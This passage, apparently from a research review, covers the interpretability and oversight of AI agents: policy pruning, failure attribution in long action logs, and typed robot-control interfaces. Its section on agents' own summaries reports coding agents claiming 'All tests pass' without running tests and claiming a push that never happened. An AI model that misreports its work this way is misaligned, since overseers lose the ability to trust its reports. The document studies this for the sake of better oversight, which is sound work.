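In those experiments, ProRL did well on both small and large problems. On a standard set with 15 jobs and 15 machines, its schedules took 9.1 per cent longer on average than the best known ones, compared with 17.0 per cent for a neural network that chose among the same five rules of thumb. With 100 jobs and 20 machines, the figures were 1.0 per cent for ProRL and 7.1 per cent for the neural network.

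The same five values describe a factory of any size, so the program can stay small because extra jobs don't require extra conditions. Its operations are also easier to inspect than the neural skills of NEXUS, since a person can apply a rule such as "shortest processing time first" by hand. However, Hu and colleagues trained ProRL separately on each scheduling problem. If a factory did the same for every new set of orders, its staff would have a new program to read each time.

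### Pruning a large tree

A designer can also let the program grow and shorten it afterwards. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, first fit a decision tree to the choices of a trained neural network. The tree can have up to 1,024 leaves, the end points at which it returns an action. They then shorten it step by step:

1. They run the tree in its environment and count how often each part is used.
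2. They remove a batch of the least-used parts, and merge neighbouring leaves that return the same action.
3. They run the smaller tree and measure its average reward. If the reward is high enough, they keep the edit. If not, they split the batch in half and try each half separately.

Each step may lower the reward by only a set amount, and never below a fixed floor. Suppose the original tree scores 200, the largest permitted drop is 10 and the floor is 160. If the current tree scores 185, the next must score at least 175, but if the current tree scores 165, the next must score at least 160. Small losses can add up until the reward reaches the floor. The method also records each accepted edit and its effect on the reward, so a person can see what the simplification removed.

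These are some of the trees it produced for a simulated Moon landing. The last column gives the standard deviation, which shows how much the reward varied.

| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 237 | 96 |
| 126 | 164 | 150 |
| 116 | 138 | 164 |
| 32 | 206 | 91 |
| 29 | 185 | 131 |

The tree with 32 leaves is 97 per cent smaller than the original, and its average reward is 13 per cent lower. The reward fell unevenly as the tree shrank, dropping to 138 at 116 leaves and later recovering. Ringer and Tokic suggest that pruning can improve a tree by removing branches that fit accidental patterns, although the variation is so large that some of the recovery may be chance. On most of their tasks, this method did better than two standard pruning methods that don't check the reward before accepting a cut.

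On harder tasks, much of the loss came before any pruning. The original network scored 3,917 on a simulated two-legged walker and the tree scored 1,815. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, the network scored 8,898 and the tree 5,023. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves is probably responsible. If so, a tree that matched these networks would need more leaves, and 1,024 is already far too many for a person to read carefully.

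They use the number of leaves as a stand-in for interpretability and leave tests with human readers to future work. They point out that a larger tree with meaningful conditions may be easier to understand than a smaller one without them. A leaf count does not distinguish a test of whether oxygen is below 10 from a test that subtracts the ball's horizontal position from the player's vertical position, like the one in the SCoBots tree for Pong.

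Removing the least-used branches first is risky for anyone checking an agent's safety, because those branches may handle rare emergencies. Ringer and Tokic recognise that a rarely used branch can be crucial and rely on the reward check to protect it, but this works only if the emergency occurs during the check. If it occurs in one episode out of a thousand, a test of 100 episodes has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. Pruning could then delete the branch without lowering the measured reward, and someone reading the shorter tree could not tell that the agent once had a response to that emergency.

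## Can errors still be found when the action log gets long?

A short program can produce a very long log. The loops that let Karel programs handle thousands of steps also add thousands of entries, and someone who wants to know why an episode failed has to search through them. Suppose a reader judges each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and the mistakes are independent. The chance of judging every step correctly is

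- 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, or 82 per cent, for a log of 10 steps
- 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13, or 13 per cent, for a log of 100 steps

To get back to 82 per cent on the longer log, the reader would have to judge 99.8 per cent of the steps correctly.

This is a simplification, because a reader can misjudge a harmless step and still find the cause of a failure. The steps in a real log also depend on each other, so someone who accepts a wrong value at step 5 will probably accept whatever the agent later calculates from it.

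### Errors that surface late

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning agent that mistook nightly hotel prices for the price of a two-night stay. The mistake entered the log at step 73, and later planning and checking steps reused the figure. The agent corrected a separate error in the food and activity budget, but the hotel total stayed wrong.

One benchmark contains 1,140 failed runs by language-model agents, averaging 156 steps each. In half of the runs, the run continued for at least 48 steps after the error that people identified as the root cause, and in 28 per cent it continued for more than 100.

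Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line. In half of the runs, the agent had made the error that decided the outcome by step 7. By about step 12, half had passed the point after which the agent never recovered, and by about step 16, half had shown a visible sign of trouble. Someone who starts reading the log at the first visible sign will often miss the error that decided the outcome.

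Reading backwards from the failure is also difficult, because later steps can be reasonable responses to a situation that an earlier error has corrupted (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *FALAT*). In the red-door example, `take_minimum` and `go_to` both worked correctly on a list that was missing door D.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the step that caused a failure and, if several agents worked together, the agent responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines an error in a failed run as decisive if correcting the action at that step, while keeping the earlier steps and letting the later ones adjust, would make the task succeed. If several steps meet this test, the earliest is the cause.

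The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together to answer a question. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, each for a single question, and their logs have at most 10 steps. The remaining system, Magentic-One, is a hand-built team of five agents, and its 58 logs have up to 130 steps.

Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs, or almost half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these until they agreed.

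Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested three ways of using the language model GPT-4o to find the errors. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. The table averages results from tests in which the model had the correct answer to the original question and tests in which it did not.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step, short logs | Exact step, Magentic-One logs |
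|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 20.3% | 6.9% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 19.1% | 4.2% |

The model was much better than chance at naming the agent that made the error, but barely better than chance at naming the step where it happened. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never named the right step. When GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it came within five steps of the error in 43 per cent of the Magentic-One logs, which could still save a person some reading.

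Newer models do much better with similar prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5. They named the exact step in 43 to 52 per cent of the short logs and 25 to 39 per cent of the Magentic-One logs. The second range is rough because the percentages imply a sample of only 28 logs.

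### Tracing what depends on what

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, improved on plain prompting by tracing how information moves through the log. Their system works in four stages:

1. It links each request to its result and each delegated task to the step that carried it out. A language model adds further links where a later step uses something from an earlier one, such as a retrieved value.
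2. It divides a long log into segments. The model reads each segment in full, alongside summaries of the others, and lists the steps that may have gone wrong.
3. For each suspect step, the model traces where the error came from and whether later steps adopted, amplified or corrected it.
4. The model compares the suspects and chooses the one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

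In one Who&When log, the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12, another compared the two rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five, when the correct answer was six.

DeFA linked these steps as 12 → 16 → 19. The ranking from step 12 had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but at step 16 the agent left it out and put the next film, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in the top ten instead. The retrieved data was correct and the final count followed from the comparison, so DeFA was right to identify step 16 as the source of the error.

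With the language model GLM-5.2, DeFA identified the exact step in 52.7 per cent of the Who&When logs, compared with 43.5 per cent for the best competing method. DeFA's accuracy was 45.8 per cent on logs of 11 to 32 steps and 17.2 per cent on logs of 33 to 130 steps. Its overall accuracy is higher because more than two thirds of the logs have 10 steps or fewer. Length may not be the only reason accuracy fell, since the longer logs also come from a different system.

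The links also helped DeFA choose among the suspect steps it had found. When Deng and colleagues removed the links from the final comparison but kept the same suspect steps, accuracy fell from 52.7 to 40.2 per cent. The suspect steps included the right one in 83.2 per cent of the logs, so DeFA's mistakes came more often from choosing the wrong suspect than from leaving the right step out.

Rafi and colleagues also label the relation between each pair of suspect steps. If a step builds on a faulty one, their system, FALAT, traces the failure back to the faulty one. FALAT usually rules out a step if a later step corrects its error or nothing uses its result. In its best configurations, FALAT identified the exact step in 46.0 per cent of the short Who&When logs and 29.1 per cent of the Magentic-One logs.

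These results may not carry over to longer logs. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested six methods on their 1,140 runs with the same language model, and FALAT came last, at 2.8 per cent. It did better with stronger models on a sample of 200 runs, reaching 18.0 per cent with one model.

### Why the scores differ so much

RecordRoute and RCTA produced some of the best results from late 2026. RecordRoute, a small trained model from Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), ranks log entries by the words and character sequences they contain. Zhang, Feng and colleagues' method, RCTA, retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether the error was already in the instructions that led to them.

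| Benchmark | Average entries per log | Source of errors | Method | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 6 | planted by researchers | RecordRoute | 90.9% |
| Who&When | 22 | ordinary failures | DeFA | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | 27 | ordinary failures | RecordRoute | 27.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | 156 | ordinary failures | RCTA | 24.1% |

Length cannot explain all of these differences, because the benchmarks also use different tasks and divide logs into steps differently. Planted errors seem to be much easier to find than ordinary ones. RecordRoute still found 86.8 per cent of planted errors when Duan and colleagues hid the content words and the task description, so planting an error may change the form of the text in ways that ordinary errors do not.

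The position of the labelled step can also inflate scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that always choosing the last step gave the correct answer 67 to 96 per cent of the time on some sets of logs. Most of the failures they studied came from agents that gave up. These runs contain no single wrong action, so by convention the label goes where the agent stopped.

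People also disagree about which step caused a failure. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step in 40.3 per cent of cases and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1 per cent. Experts settled the disagreements, but a method that misses the official step may still have found one that a careful person would choose.

Definitions of which error caused the failure also differ. Suppose an agent invents a fact at step 4 and a fact-checking agent misses it at step 6. Step 4 is to blame under Who&When's definition, because it is the earliest error whose correction would save the task. Chen, Wang and colleagues, who built TraceElephant, would blame step 6 under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), because the system could still have recovered until then.

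On very long logs, a model may stop searching too soon. In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models 50 records with a median length of 286,000 tokens and asked for the type of root cause. Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 out of 1 on its first attempt. Repeated prompts to look for unread evidence raised the score to 0.608, while prompts to reconsider raised it only to 0.479. With GPT-5.5, both kinds of prompt worked equally well. On much shorter logs, the extra prompts often led models to replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

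### Reading the agent's summary instead

A busy reader may skip the log and rely on the agent's own summary. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared such summaries with the logs of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The surrounding software, not the agent, writes the log, recording each call as the agent makes it.

The average summary mentioned 9.4 per cent of the actions in its session, largely because the summaries were short. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical summary made four claims, each of which could match only one action. A language model that tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone scored 0.20 out of 1, also partly because the summaries were short.

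The content of the summaries is more worrying. When an agent followed its stated plan, its summary tended to match the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its summary resembled the plan instead of what it had done. Developers were no more likely to change the code when an agent had departed from its plan, so the departure itself was not a sign of bad work.

Some claims had no support in the log. One summary included "All tests pass", although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another included a claim that the agent had sent its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no such command.

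Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not establish how common such claims are. In a sample of 99 claims that were hard to match automatically, a language model judged 67 per cent supported, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36 per cent. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's count.

### Would typed operations help?

Most of this evidence comes from language-model agents, often several working together, that exchange free text. A log from a programmatic action interface should be easier to search in some respects, partly because it includes the inputs to each operation. Who&When logs contain only what each agent produced. Chen and colleagues found that a model identified the exact step where the error occurred in about 30 per cent of their logs when it had the inputs and a description of the system, but in 17 per cent when it had only the outputs.

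Typed inputs and outputs also make many dependencies explicit. DeFA needs a language model to work out which steps used which results, and Deng and colleagues list missed or mistaken links as a limitation. In the red-door log, doors B and C are the output of `filter_colour` and the input of `measure_distance`, so ordinary code can trace the connection. If a wrong result at step 100 depends on a chain of only ten calls, the reader from the opening example has to judge ten steps instead of 100, and the chance of judging every one correctly rises from 13 to 82 per cent.

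A fixed interface can also make it possible to find errors by replaying actions. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that serve customers through a fixed set of airline or shop operations, where success depends on the final state of a database. They looked for the agent's first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. This test identifies the decisive error without relying on anyone's reading of the log. But only 66 of 596 failures contained such a step. In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the job.

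Explicit links between log entries still don't show whether a neural selector that sees the whole screen used the linked values. They also miss effects that pass through the environment. If an agent locks a door at step 10 and that door blocks its way at step 90, no value passes between the two entries, so no link connects them.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find the same errors more easily in a typed log than in free text. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) describes AgentScope, a system that converts raw logs into structured graphs before a language model diagnoses them. It identified the exact step where the error occurred in 28 to 31 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 4 per cent for a model that read the raw log. However, AgentScope also weighs competing explanations in a separate stage, so the structure may account for only part of the improvement.

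*STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) compares two web agents, one of which records its work as a hierarchy. A language model diagnoses each agent's failures from its own log, and a judge compares the diagnoses without knowing which agent is which. This design cannot isolate the effect of the log's format, because the agents also behave differently.

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) separates the effect of format from that of content, but it tests agents correcting their own invalid actions in text-based tasks rather than people reading logs. Replacing raw error messages with typed fields raised the success rate by 44 percentage points for one model and 42 for another. Giving the same information in ordinary prose raised it by 42 points for both. Feedback that left out the list of permitted actions helped very little. If human readers respond the same way, a typed log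 may help mainly by making designers record information that free text often omits.

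## What does a readable set of operations cost in performance and flexibility?

A typed log requires someone to define the operations first, and the agent can then do only what those operations allow. Kohler and colleagues found that the trade-off between readability and performance varied from task to task, but they changed the form of the policy, not the operations it could call. The best evidence on the operations comes from CaP-X, a test bed in which Fu and colleagues offered high-level and low-level operations for the same robot tasks.

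### The same tasks with higher and lower operations

In CaP-X, language models write Python programs that control robot arms. The low-level perception operations include SAM 3, which finds the parts of an image that match a phrase, and Molmo 2, which points to an object that fits a description. The low-level control operations propose grasps, calculate joint angles for a target position, move the joints, and open or close the gripper. Engineers combined these into high-level operations such as `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")`, which returns a position and orientation for the gripper.

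Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks: lifting a cube, stacking cubes, restacking them, wiping up a spill, inserting a peg, lifting an object with two arms, and passing one from arm to arm. They ran 100 trials of each task in each setting. In four of the settings, the model had to write one complete program without seeing any results:

1. High-level operations, with exact object positions from the simulator.
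2. High-level operations, with positions estimated from camera images.
3. Low-level operations, with camera images and examples of how to use the operations.
4. Low-level operations, with camera images but no examples.

Average success rose at each step from the fourth setting to the first. Only the step from the third to the second raised the level of the operations. The other steps added examples or removed perception errors. Programs that failed to run explain only part of the difference in success between the levels.

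Seven of the researchers also wrote programs with the same operations, which succeeded in 88.5 per cent of trials on average. No model matched that rate with a single program. The comparison favours the researchers because they could run and correct their programs before the test. They needed a few hours for the simple tasks, but two to three weeks for each harder one, such as inserting the peg.

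The performance gap between high-level and low-level operations narrowed when models could try again. After each program ran, the model received the printed output, any error messages and a text description of what had changed in the scene before writing the next. Each new program started from the scene as the previous one had left it. With low-level operations and this feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better than it had with high-level operations and a single program. It could also match the results it got with high-level operations and the same feedback.

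Fu and colleagues then built CaP-Agent0, an agent that starts from the low-level operations and adds nine helper functions, which a model extracted from earlier successful programs. At each turn, the agent combines several candidate programs. It matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. One version stacked cubes in 98 of 100 trials, but it completed the two-arm handover in only 20 and never inserted the peg.

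But repeated attempts take time. Li and colleagues cite a median of 845 seconds per episode for CaP-X on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark of simulated household tasks with altered scenes and instructions. The average cost was 68 cents.

### What a high-level call leaves out

Fu and colleagues argue that high-level operations raise success rates but limit what a program can express. In the spill task, one model's program used Molmo 2 to point to the brown spill and SAM 3 to outline it from that point. If this failed, the program searched for a "stain", and then for "brown liquid". With a `find_spill` operation, the robot would have these alternatives only if the designer had thought of them. The alternatives also matter to someone reading the program, because a search for "brown liquid" might have found a cup of coffee instead of the spill.

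A set of operations can limit performance by leaving out physical controls. For example, no sequence of "move" and "grasp" calls can make up for being unable to set how stiffly a robot arm resists contact. Li and colleagues describe GenCHiP, a system whose programs can set this stiffness. Together with estimates of object positions, this improved results more than threefold on a benchmark of precise tasks that involve contact.

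To illustrate the two levels, Fu and colleagues print two programs by Gemini 3 Pro. One lifts a red cube with a few high-level calls. The other needs many low-level lines to do the work of just one of those calls. Another low-level program in the paper shows what such lines involve. To find a grasp for the red cube, it does the following:

1. It takes a colour image, a depth image and the position of the camera.
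2. It searches for "red cube" with SAM 3 and keeps the region with the highest score.
3. It passes that region to the grasp planner and keeps the grasp with the highest score.
4. It converts the grasp from the camera's coordinates to those of the robot's surroundings.

In the high-level version, `sample_grasp_pose("red cube")` covers all four steps. A reader who knows no geometry can check that the program names the right object and closes the gripper before lifting. The low-level version also shows that step 2 has no minimum score, so the robot will reach for a poor match if SAM 3 finds nothing better. But checking the coordinate conversion takes some expertise, and SAM 3 and the grasp planner remain opaque.

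The low-level program also contains its own definition of success. It treats the cube as lifted if its average height is above 15 centimetres, and otherwise opens the gripper and tries again. From the code, a reader can work out that the robot would drop a cube it was holding at 12 centimetres, which a log entry such as `is_lifted: false` would not show.

High-level calls can still expose errors if the log includes their results. In one restacking attempt, `sample_grasp_pose` returned a point for the red cube near the robot's base, while `get_object_pose` located the cube about 65 centimetres away. The model detected the mismatch, which a person could also have seen from those two lines, and added a check to its next program.

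### Training a model on the high-level operations

Fu and colleagues also trained a small code-writing model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, to use the high-level operations. They call this CaP-RL. For each of three tasks, they trained the model for 50 rounds with GRPO, the group-relative method described earlier, using rewards from the simulator. Training used exact object positions, because perception errors would have made some correct programs fail and earn no reward, but the tests used estimated positions.

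| Task | Before training | After training | Human-written program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube, simulation | 25% | 80% | 93% |
| Stack cubes, simulation | 4% | 44% | 73% |
| Wipe up a spill, simulation | 30% | 93% | 100% |
| Lift a cube, real robot | 24% | 84% | 92% |
| Stack cubes, real robot | 12% | 76% | 84% |

The improvement carried over to a real robot arm without further training. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the shared interface, since the model learned to combine calls that are the same in simulation and on the robot. Each real-robot figure comes from only 25 trials. The human-written program also stacked cubes more reliably on the real robot than in simulation, so the real task may have been easier.

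The operations are high-level enough that a reader can see what training changed. One program written before training moves the gripper above the green cube and opens it without picking up the red one. It also assumes a height of five centimetres. A program written after training grasps the red cube first and calculates the stacking height from the measured sizes of both cubes. A reader can also see that this second program never checks whether the gripper is holding anything before moving it to the green cube.

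### Interfaces with two or three operations

The models in the CaP-X tests date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger models seem to need less help. Li and colleagues' OpenRUA system gives an agent little more than a terminal, the robot's standard software interface and some documentation. With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0 per cent of CaP-X trials. It could revise its work during a trial, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 88.5 per cent for fixed human-written programs.

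Ready-made operations can even lower a strong model's success rate. In another study that Li and colleagues cite, access to skills selected for each task raised a weaker model's success rate from 11 to 63 per cent, but the strongest model's rate fell from 92 to 61 per cent when it could act only through skills.

In 2026, several groups reduced the fixed interface to a few basic calls. In *EmbodyAgent*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to control a simulated robot arm through two operations. `env.observation()` returns two camera images and the state of the arm, and `env.action(a)` makes one small movement specified by seven numbers. The model has to write an explanation before each program.

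The untrained model failed all 100 test episodes because it did not follow the required format. After training on 100 successful episodes from a stronger model, it succeeded in 14 of the test episodes. After 64 rounds of reinforcement learning on its own attempts, it succeeded in 84. The median number of calls to the model per episode fell from 36 to 11, because it learned to write programs that did more before it observed the environment again.

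Dai and colleagues ran this training once, on ten similar tasks, and chose which version to report by its score on the same 100 test episodes. The figure of 84 is therefore probably somewhat high. They also didn't test a version with named manipulation operations, so the experiment doesn't show how much removing them helped or hurt.

In *EmbodiedEvo*, an agent first practises each task in a single scene with four primitives, one of which resets the scene. It saves reusable code, called Skills, and written advice, called Lessons. New agents then receive both as read-only files and attempt the task in other scenes during the test, without the reset primitive.

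With this experience, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 37.8 per cent of 2,100 test episodes, compared with a published 22.5 per cent for the same model without it. In a smaller comparison on identical scenes, success rose from 8.5 to 30.2 per cent, and the average cost per episode rose from $4.06 to $5.73. On tasks that need precision, such as inserting a key, the agents succeeded in only 13.3 per cent of episodes. The best learned policy in the comparison, which outputs movements directly, reached 35.2 per cent.

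### Optional and compulsory operations in navigation

A third study, *Embodied Agents Take Control* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether higher-level operations help when the agent doesn't have to use them. It gave 14 models two tools for following directions through simulated buildings. `observe` returns one image from a forward-facing camera, and `step` moves forward, turns left or right, or stops. The agents had no map and no signal when they hit something. The best two models reached the goal in 82 and 83 per cent of episodes, compared with 94 per cent for one human tester using the same tools.

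The researchers then added waypoints, which are destinations suggested by a trained network, and a system that builds a map as the agent moves. The table shows success rates over 100 episodes. Many of the figures come from a single run, so small differences mean little.

| Model | Basic moves only | Waypoints only | Both | Both, with a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 5% | 43% | not tested | not tested |
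| Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 59% | 51% | 56% |
| Opus 5 | 71% | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| Opus 5.5 | 82% | 84% | 86% | 88% |
| Fable 5.1 | 83% | 81% | 83% | 86% |

Compulsory waypoints helped the weaker models greatly but barely helped the strongest ones. The strongest models did best when they had a map and could choose between waypoints and basic moves. Optional waypoints also reduced the number of model calls by 41 per cent for Opus 5.5, so the log would be shorter to read.

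Fixing the order of the steps reduced strong models' success more than fixing the operations did. Zhou and colleagues ran the same models in two earlier systems that determine when to query the model and what to do with its answer. Fable 5.1's success fell from 83 to 62 per cent in both. GPT-5.5, a weaker model, improved slightly, from 46 per cent to 49 in one system and 54 in the other. A reviewer of such a workflow would know in advance which steps the agent takes and in what order, but a strong model's success rate can be about 20 percentage points lower.

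### Where the logic goes

A reviewer can read the description of the two operations in a minute but learns little from it, because `env.action` permits almost any movement the arm can make. By contrast, an interface that offers only "pick up", "place" and "open drawer" rules out many behaviours before the agent starts. Dai and colleagues also note that their Python process is not a security sandbox, so the two operations limit how the program can move the robot but not what else the code can do on the computer.

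EmbodyAgent moves most of the logic into readable programs, but the model writes new ones in every episode. The explanations are of limited help because, as with PlanPO, the reward doesn't depend on whether they are true.

The logs of these programs showed a problem that was not visible in the success rate. From round 21 of training, more and more test episodes failed with runtime errors, reaching 63 to 69 out of 100 in rounds 24 to 32, yet success kept rising until round 26. Dai and colleagues found that error messages stayed in the model's history and influenced its later programs. Attempts that succeeded despite repeated errors could still earn a reward, which reinforced the faulty code.

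With the navigation tools, the logic is in the model's choices between calls. In one published episode, the agent made 20 observations and 111 basic moves. The log of calls shows every turn but not which doorway the agent was heading for. Zhou and colleagues used a model to sort 44 failures by Opus 5.5 on tasks with directions. In 15 the agent chose the wrong target or route, and in another 15 it stopped in the wrong place. A call such as `go_to(kitchen_door)` would record the intended target, which is missing from a sequence like "forward, forward, left". The model's written reasoning may mention the target, if the reasoning is accurate.

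Even a basic move can have a misleading log entry. When Zhou and colleagues put the agent on a four-legged robot, `step` reported the movement the agent had requested, whether or not the robot completed it. If the robot turned too little, the agent continued in the wrong direction, and the log recorded the turn as complete.

When agents build their own operations, function names again hide some of the logic. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents SpeedRunner, in which one agent attempts tasks and another edits a shared library of functions after every ten attempts. In a grid world called BabyAI, the success rate rose from about 67 per cent to nearly 100, while the agent's text output fell to roughly an eighth of its previous level.

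The log is shorter, but the library behind it can be hard to follow. In the survival game Crafter, the longest chains of functions calling other functions averaged 8.7 calls. SpeedRunner also hides helper functions from the acting agent to keep its list of options short. In one example, the function `travel_to_resource` often failed to find its target, so the editing agent added a helper that searches the surrounding area. A reader who knew the old version of the function could easily misunderstand a later log. Huang and colleagues save every version of the library and record the basic actions within each call, partly to help the editing agent find functions that fail without an error, and people would need the same records to interpret the log.

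### Fixed sets and self-built sets

Fu and colleagues favour letting agents build their own operations. They want researchers to judge general-purpose agents mainly on low-level operations, because success with high-level ones may reflect the designer's work more than the agent's. They also expect agents to recover useful structure from their own successful programs, as in CaP-Agent0's library. *EmbodiedEvo* partly supports this approach, but its results also indicate that the quality of a self-built set depends on the agent that builds it. GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker model than Astra, succeeded in 2.5 per cent of episodes with the Skills and Lessons it had written itself and in 12.0 per cent with Astra's.

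Other designers want operations that people or software can check before the robot moves. Li and colleagues describe a system that gives a coding agent a contract listing the robot's skills and permitted operators, and rejects any program that violates it. NeSyRo checks generated code against a formal specification and tests whether the conditions for each skill hold. On a real arm with a limited view of the scene, NeSyRo succeeded in 57.5 per cent of trials and took 7 irreversible actions, while Code as Policies succeeded in 10.6 per cent and took 53. These checks require operations with stated conditions, and a bare "act" command has none.

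A restrictive form can also reduce performance. In one comparison that Li and colleagues report, agents succeeded in 70 per cent of trials when they could write ordinary programs across several files. Agents succeeded in 34 per cent with behaviour trees, which arrange actions and checks in a fixed hierarchy, and in 18 per cent with finite-state machines. Some of this difference may come from the models, because the researchers used different ones for the last two forms.

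One compromise is to let the agent build freely and then freeze the result. In ACE-CaP-0, which Li and colleagues also describe, Claude Opus 5.5 developed programs on two real robot arms. The frozen programs then succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks, without an agent or a person intervening. A reviewer could read such a program once and know that the same code will run next time. Freezing gives less assurance in *EmbodiedEvo*, because its test agents still write new code around the frozen Skills. A reviewer would also have to read separate Skills and Lessons for each of its benchmark's 42 tasks.

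Some agents now add operations that nobody can review by reading code. In ELEVATE, another system in the survey by Li and colleagues, a coding agent controls a four-legged robot with an arm. If the robot keeps failing a task because it lacks a movement skill, the agent writes a reward function and uses it to train a new controller in simulation. With the new controllers, the robot succeeded in at least 98 per cent of trials on five tasks that the original controller could not do, while agents with a fixed library failed. As with the skills in NEXUS, a person can read the reward function but not the trained controller.
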